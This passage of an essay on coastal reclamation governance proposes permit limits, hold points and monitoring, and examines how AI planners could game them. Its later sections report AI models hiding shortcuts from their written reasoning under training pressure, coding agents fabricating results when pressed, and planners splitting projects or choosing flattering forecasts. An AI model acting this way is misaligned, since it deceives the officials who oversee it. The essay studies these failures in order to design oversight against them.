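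The rule's effect depends largely on an exception for actions taken under "any applicable law or regulation". C2ES Action (2026), which backed the bill, commissioned and published a memo from the law firm Arnold & Porter in reply to 17 state attorneys general. Under the memo's interpretation of the exception, agencies can keep applying general environmental laws. Earthjustice doubts that courts will read the exception so broadly, because that reading would cancel most of the rule. Both readings are plausible, and agencies that act before courts settle the question take a financial risk. Under the original text, an agency that couldn't justify its action owed the developer 25 to 50 percent of its costs, according to Jaramillo. Bookbinder says the amended version still exposes agencies to billions of dollars in penalties.

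According to Bookbinder, the law also lets agencies disregard research published after they announce a review. A court that finds the review inadequate can only send it back for correction, and the permit stays in force meanwhile. Most reclamation projects in American waters need a fill permit, and courts reviewing such a permit's compliance with the Clean Water Act can order a correction only where a defect presents an "imminent and substantial danger". A state that refuses to certify a project's effect on water quality must prove that no reasonable condition would make the project acceptable, but it needs no such proof to certify one. The Arnold & Porter memo calls the higher standard of proof for refusal meaningful but "by no means insurmountable".

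Deadlines now apply to nearly every stage of a review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) reports that if a delay lasts long enough, the head of a key agency is barred from traveling more than 25 miles from headquarters, even if the agency is short of staff. Slow reviews do have drawbacks, but this penalty gives the official a personal reason to approve the file as it stands, and AI drafting tools will make it easy to produce a file that looks complete.

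The law may allow hold points if agencies write them into the permit at the start. The Arnold & Porter memo argues that enforcing a permit's existing terms doesn't usually count as altering it. On that reading, which no court has tested yet, an agency could enforce a condition such as "the last gap stays open until the agency approves its closure" if it was in the original permit, but might be unable to add it five years later.

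### Who signs for people elsewhere, or not yet born

All these rules leave the decision with the government of the place where the project is built. At Saemangeum, many people in the surrounding province wanted the dike because their region had missed the economic growth of the 1970s and 1980s. The fishers in the next estuary had less influence, and Australians who noticed that fewer great knots were arriving had no vote.

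Countries usually give their neighbours a say in such projects by consulting them. The Espoo Convention, a 1991 United Nations treaty, requires a country to notify and consult its neighbours about projects likely to do them significant harm. Denmark consulted Sweden about Lynetteholm on this basis, heard its objections, and went ahead. The two countries had decided jointly to build the Øresund link, which Sweden needed as much as Denmark did, but a neighbour that gains nothing from a project has no comparable influence over it.

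Giving everyone affected a veto would go too far. If ten parties each had an independent 90 percent chance of agreeing, all ten would agree only about 35 percent of the time, and any of them could demand payment for a signature. It seems better to agree on limits for shared waters and species before anyone proposes a project, and to require a neighbour's consent only for projects that would exceed those limits.

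People not yet born can't be consulted, so someone has to speak for them. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can review what public bodies do and publish recommendations but can't block a decision. The commissioner opposed a motorway across the Gwent Levels, wetlands reclaimed from the sea centuries ago. In 2019 the first minister rejected the road, although a planning inspector had recommended it and the government had spent £114 million on preparations. It surely helped that construction hadn't started. The first minister cited the cost and the damage to wildlife, so the commissioner may have made little difference.

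A stronger version would require such a commissioner's signature, but only at hold points after which a loss becomes permanent. The commissioner could delay the work until the developer answered a specific question, such as where the displaced birds would feed, but could not block it permanently. Because delay can also do permanent harm, it would need a time limit, and the government would need to be free to build temporary flood defences in the meantime.

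## A full set of limits for one project, tested against the record

An official who has to approve a dike, or speak for people not yet born, needs written limits to judge the dike by. The specification below is an untried proposal for the bay example, and both the bay and the numbers are invented. It combines fixed limits, a penalty, a preference for reversible steps and human approval, because each of these misses harms that another can catch.

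### The proposed clauses

1. Baseline. Before the planner starts its search, people with no stake in the project measure the bay for three years and forecast its next 50 years without the project. The fixed limits refer to the measured level and the penalty refers to the forecast.
2. Boundary. The assessment covers the bay, the seabed that supplies the sand, any neighbouring bay that displaced birds or fishers might use, and the uses the government assumed when it valued the land. All projects in the bay share one set of limits.
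3. Fixed limits. Water exchange and shorebird feeding must each stay at or above 0.5 of today's level, even if the forecast is 0.2 too high. A second team, which took no part in the search, makes the forecast for this test.
4. Penalty. The fishery has no agreed limit. The planner loses 60 points times the share of the fishery that a design destroys beyond what the mildest permitted design would destroy. If a design's penalty exceeds 10 points, the planner must ask a person before choosing it.
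5. Undoing. For each step, the planner states what reversal would cost, how long it would take and what would stay lost. It schedules removable work first, and gives up as much as 5 points of net benefit to postpone a permanent step.
6. Hold points. A named official must approve the dredging of sand, the first load of fill, the closing of the last gap in any dike or wall, and every new use of the land. The official sees the designs the planner rejected and has 60 days to decide. Without an answer, the step waits.
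7. Monitoring. A body that the developer can neither hire nor dismiss measures the bay until 20 years after construction. If water exchange averages below 0.7 over any three months, contractors stop, and the government pays for no further work until that body releases it.

The limits and the penalty use different baselines. The limits use levels that surveyors have measured, so that nobody can loosen them by forecasting a decline. The penalty uses the forecast, so that the planner isn't penalized for the loss of fish that would have disappeared anyway.

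The rule about asking a person comes from Lindner and colleagues, who suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the designers should give feedback. Suppose engineers find a second site for the island that is worth 63 points instead of 60 but would leave 0.8 of the fishery instead of 0.9. Its penalty is 6 points, so it scores 57 and the planner keeps the original site. A third site, worth 75 points and leaving 0.7 of the fishery, has a penalty of 12 points. It would score 63 and win, but the penalty is high enough that the planner would first have to ask a person.

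The five points for postponing a permanent step are a crude substitute for the value of waiting, which depends on what a later survey might find. The monitoring level of 0.7 is less arbitrary. The island's forecast is 0.9, so a reading of 0.7 means the forecast was wrong by the whole margin, while the bay is still well above its limit.

### The water limit in numbers

A design passes the limit on water exchange if:

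forecast − 0.2 ≥ 0.5

| Option | Forecast water exchange | If the forecast is 0.2 too high | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed dike | 0.1 | None | Fails |
| Dike with wide openings | 0.6 | 0.4 | Fails |
| Offshore island | 0.9 | 0.7 | Passes |

The limit on shorebird feeding gives the same result, since feeding could fall to 0.3 under the dike with openings but only to 0.6 under the island. The planner therefore chooses the island, which scores 20 points lower than the dike with openings.

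Engineers could still make that dike acceptable by widening its openings until both forecasts reached 0.7. If this didn't help the fishery, the dike would receive a 12-point penalty, so it would score higher than the island only if the wider openings lowered its score by less than another 8 points.

The margin of 0.2 should come from comparing old forecasts with later measurements in similar bays. If nobody has kept such records, the margin is a guess, and the government should publish it as a guess before the search begins.

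### Which missed effects the clauses would have caught

The limit on water exchange would have ruled out all three closed dikes in South Korea and Japan, preventing every harm that came from shutting out the tide. The main advantage of limiting a cause is that it also prevents harms nobody foresaw. The table presents a harder test, in which the government has waived this limit.

| Missed or underestimated effect | Clause that would have caught it | Stage |
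|---|---|---|
| Lack of oxygen in Lake Shihwa | Fixed limits: the second team's forecast, if it included how long water would stay in the lake | Choice of design |
| More wastewater at Shihwa than planned | Hold point, if the official insisted on working sewage plants | Before the last gap closed |
| Pollution from building on Shihwa's new land | Hold point for new uses | After the dike closed |
| Fall in shorebirds at Saemangeum | Fixed limit on shorebird feeding | Choice of design |
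| More shellfish digging in the Geum estuary | Boundary, if someone asked where the fishers would go | Before the search |
| Switch from farmland to industry at Saemangeum | None in time to save the flat | – |
| Poor shellfish harvests outside Isahaya Bay | None, because the cause is still disputed | – |
| Decline of Hong Kong's dolphins | None, because several causes overlap | – |
| Combined blocking by projects near Copenhagen | Boundary, which sets one limit for all of them | Before the search |

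The shorebird limit works at Saemangeum because it counts food lost at the site, wherever the birds go afterwards.

These results overstate how well the specification works, because its clauses are based on failures that are already known. A fairer test would apply it to old projects that had no influence on its wording. Identifying a problem is also not enough to prevent it, as the sewage at Shihwa showed.

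### Splitting the project

A planner may treat limits as conditions to satisfy at the lowest cost. Developers have long done this by dividing a project into pieces too small for the rules to cover.

In 2014 a Chinese developer and a company owned by the Malaysian state of Johor were reclaiming land for Forest City, a new town across the strait from Singapore. Reclamation of more than 50 acres required an environmental assessment. The Edge Financial Daily (2014) reported that a Johor official said the project needed none because the work covered 49 acres. Eco-Business' *‘Forest City’ developer asked to submit DEIA report* gives the total area as about 2,000 hectares, roughly 100 times that size.

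The authorities then demanded a full assessment and ordered the work to stop. The developer announced it would cut the project by a third and divide it into four islands, according to Eco-Business' *A civic outcry in Malaysia*. But MIT's *The Stop Work Order* cites reports that the developer had resumed filling despite the order. For this reason, the monitoring clause withholds payment as well as permission.

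An AI planner could arrive at 49 acres without intending to deceive. If projects of 50 acres or more need an assessment that adds cost and delay, the cheapest plan is to split the project into smaller pieces.

The shared limits in the boundary clause remove most of this advantage, because each piece can use only the allowance that earlier pieces left. Somebody must still decide which works belong together. A parliamentary document from Transportministeriet quotes one test, which counts the combined effect of projects with an objective and chronological connection.

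Lynetteholm shows how hard that test can be to apply. The assessment described in Transportministeriet (2021) covered only building and running the peninsula as new land and a soil depot, and left its road, metro and housing for later. The campaign group Klimabevægelsen sued, arguing among other things that the state had split the project unlawfully. That claim was still before the court in May 2026, according to *Orientering om status for retssag om Lynetteholm anlagt af Klimabevægelsen* (2026).

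The group dropped its claims about water flow that month because it doubted it could gather enough evidence within the case. A new model had found that Lynetteholm and several other projects would together have only a "marginal" effect on the Baltic. Klimabevægelsen still disputes the assessment of salt flow but acknowledges that one of the original critics reviewed the new model and considers it valid. An assessment of several projects' combined effects can therefore support allowing them, not only stopping them.

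The remedy has two drawbacks. A harmless first stage may have to wait while forecasters study a town that may never be built. Early projects can also use up an allowance that a more valuable project will need later.

### Choosing a flattering forecast

A developer can also get a design approved by changing the forecast. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes the equivalent in research, where someone tries many settings of a language model and reports only the one that gives the desired result. Readers can't tell such a result from a real discovery. The paper notes that the same settings may give similar output again, so the result may even look reproducible.

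Suppose the planner can choose among ten tide models for the dike with openings, and the models' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true water exchange is 0.6, the most favourable estimate will average about 0.75, so the dike passes a limit that it should fail.

Searching hard can have the same effect when the planner has only one model. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) tested simulated robots that compare many possible movements and pick those with the best predicted score, using a scoring model trained on people's judgments of video clips. In one task, a robot that copied demonstrations opened a drawer in all 10 attempts. When it instead searched hard for movements that scored well under a model trained on 300 human judgments, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 attempts. The judgments were accurate, matching the true ranking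 in about 98 percent of the pairs where the person had a preference.

Bakshi and Bose also prove how far such a forecast can mislead. If the planner picks one design out of *N*, the forecast can exaggerate that design's advantage over the average design by at most:

greatest exaggeration = σ · √(*N* − 1)

Here σ measures how much the forecast's error varies from one design to another. With a σ of 0.05 and 17 designs, the largest possible exaggeration is 0.05 × 4, or 0.2, which equals the margin in the water limit. With 101 designs it is 0.5, so a margin that is large enough for a short list of designs may be too small for a long one. The typical exaggeration is much smaller, because the worst case requires nearly all the variation in error to come from the chosen design.

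Checks that work on ordinary designs can also fail on the unusual ones that a search favours. In *WingBench*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had AI agents and conventional optimizers design aircraft wings. A fast model predicted a wing's performance in about a second, while a detailed simulation took about 30 processor-hours. Of 6,629 requests for the detailed simulation, 4,009 returned no valid score, often because the software couldn't process the shape. The fast model frequently predicted good scores in the parts of the design space where this happened. The simulation could not confirm these predictions, but its failures don't prove that the wings would have flown badly.

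The second team's forecast is the simplest remedy, but it requires another set of surveys and calculations. The team should finalize its model before seeing the design, then test the model on tides measured afterwards, which may add a year. Ordinary preregistration, in which researchers commit to a method in advance, is weak protection if they could try out the model beforehand. The p-hacking paper therefore proposes committing to a method for the next language model before anyone can use that model.

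Auditors can also test the planner. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes rerunning an AI agent on parts of its data to estimate how often it selects an analysis because the result looks favourable. For the bay, auditors could give the planner different samples of the tide records and check whether it switches models whenever another one makes its design look better. This requires a planner they can rerun many times. *Fidelity Regret* (2026) estimates, before the search for a design begins, how much a simulator's errors would matter if someone optimized designs against it.

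Another remedy is to search less hard. Bakshi and Bose used rankings of 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals to estimate the scoring model's error, then limited the search accordingly. This was the safest fix they tried. On two tasks it scored 86 to 94 percent as high as copying demonstrations did, but it was too cautious where searching would have helped. It also can't detect an error that the scoring model shares with the person doing the ranking.

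### Moving harm to places nobody measures

Any limit on an average can allow severe local harm. An average water exchange of 0.7 could mean full exchange in 70 percent of the bay and none in the rest. Similarly, a limit on total shorebird feeding can allow severe harm to a single species. The *Saemangeum Report* lists the critically endangered spoon-billed sandpiper among the species that declined by 30 percent or more, but the bird is so rare that its decline hardly affects a count of tens of thousands.

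A project can also harm a neighbouring country. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2014) warned that reclamation in Johor could erode the seabed and shore defences supporting a bridge between the two countries, and could affect fish farms in the strait. According to MIT, fish deaths had already affected at least ten farms and 250 fishers up to three kilometres from Forest City, but nobody proved that the reclamation caused them. Measurements taken before the work began would have made the cause easier to establish.

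Timing is another way round a limit. Using 24 years of measurements, Baek, Guerreiro and colleagues (2024), in *Coastal environmental changes after the Saemangeum seawall construction*, attribute continuing stress on the coastal environment partly to irregular operation of the sluice gates. A design that passes its test can therefore still do harm because of how people run it. Operators could even open the gates only when inspectors come. *AI Safety Gridworlds* gives a real example of this behaviour, in which some diesel cars polluted less when their software detected an emissions test.

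The remedy is to set limits for each part of the bay and for the worst month as well as the average, to protect rare species separately, and to measure continuously at some locations withheld from the planner. This adds the cost of the instruments and causes more false alarms. If each of 20 stations has an independent 5 percent chance of falsely reporting a breach, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. The monitoring body could require a second reading before it stops the work, but real damage would then continue for longer.

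### Shaping what the approver sees

An official at a hold point depends partly on the planner's own account of its work, and training can make that account less honest. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. In the results, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

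Someone relying on the written reasoning would thus have missed about 11% of shortcuts at the start of the run and 36% at the end. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer covered the reasoning, shortcuts kept appearing in the model's reasoning about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the increase in missed shortcuts.

Pressure can come from instructions as well as training. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested two agents on rerunning published analyses from the original code and data. Researchers then worded the request to encourage results that matched the published ones. In one case, both agents abandoned their correct judgment that the analysis couldn't be completed and invented plausible results using figures from the original paper. Average accuracy stayed the same or improved under this pressure, so an average score would have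 hidden the fabrication. An official who asks a planner to "confirm that the bay stays above 0.5" invites the same behaviour.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that Google responds by not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. For the bay project, the government should likewise never score the planner on how reassuring its notes are. The monitoring body should check the calculations and survey files directly, and the official should ask what the water exchange will be without saying which answer would allow approval. This takes more of the reviewers' time, and officials will have to read notes that openly discuss bad ideas. They may be tempted to train those ideas out of the notes, which would bring back the original problem.

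### When strict limits do harm

The strongest objection to the specification is that it could stop projects that people need. The dike at Isahaya was partly a flood defence, and the limit on water exchange would have forbidden it no matter how much danger the people behind it faced.

Even without a flood risk, the margin sacrifices a lot. If the forecast for the dike with openings has a standard error of 0.1 and no bias, the dike has an 84 percent chance of meeting the limit on water exchange. Rejecting it gives up 20 points for certain to avoid a 16 percent chance of breaking the limit. On water exchange alone, that is worthwhile only if breaking the limit would do at least 126 points of harm. People who think the harm would be smaller have a good case for a smaller margin.

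Clean energy creates a different conflict because most of its benefits fall outside the bay. Birds Korea's *Saemangeum* objects that solar panels built as "green growth" now cover a once productive tidal flat. The dike had closed 17 years before the group photographed the site in 2023, so leaving out the panels wouldn't by itself have brought back the birds. The objection would be stronger against a project that filled a living tidal flat to hold panels that could go on roofs. Tidal power can help a bay that is already closed, as at Shihwa.

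The specification could allow for flood defences by counting a flood as a harm of doing nothing. If a flood counts as 100 points of harm and has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, a year's delay adds an average of 2 points. Four hold points of 60 days each would then add about 1.3 points. If each took 14 months, as the expert review at Saemangeum did, they would add more than 9. The government could also put up removable defences without waiting for approval, provided it took them down or applied for permission within two years. However, officials might keep renewing a temporary barrier indefinitely.

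A permanent defence that breaks a limit would need a stricter procedure, like Hong Kong's test of overriding public need. The builder would have to show that the danger is real and that no design within the limits would deal with it. A minister would then publish a new limit before the planner searched again. Approving a finished design that breaks the old limit would be quicker, but it would let the planner determine the size of the exception.

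Developers would have a reason to describe ports as flood defences, so the exception should cover only what the defence requires. Suppose 30 of the closed dike's 100 points came from flood protection and the rest from land for a port. If a wall along the shore could protect the same houses, the dike would not qualify for the exception, however valuable the port.
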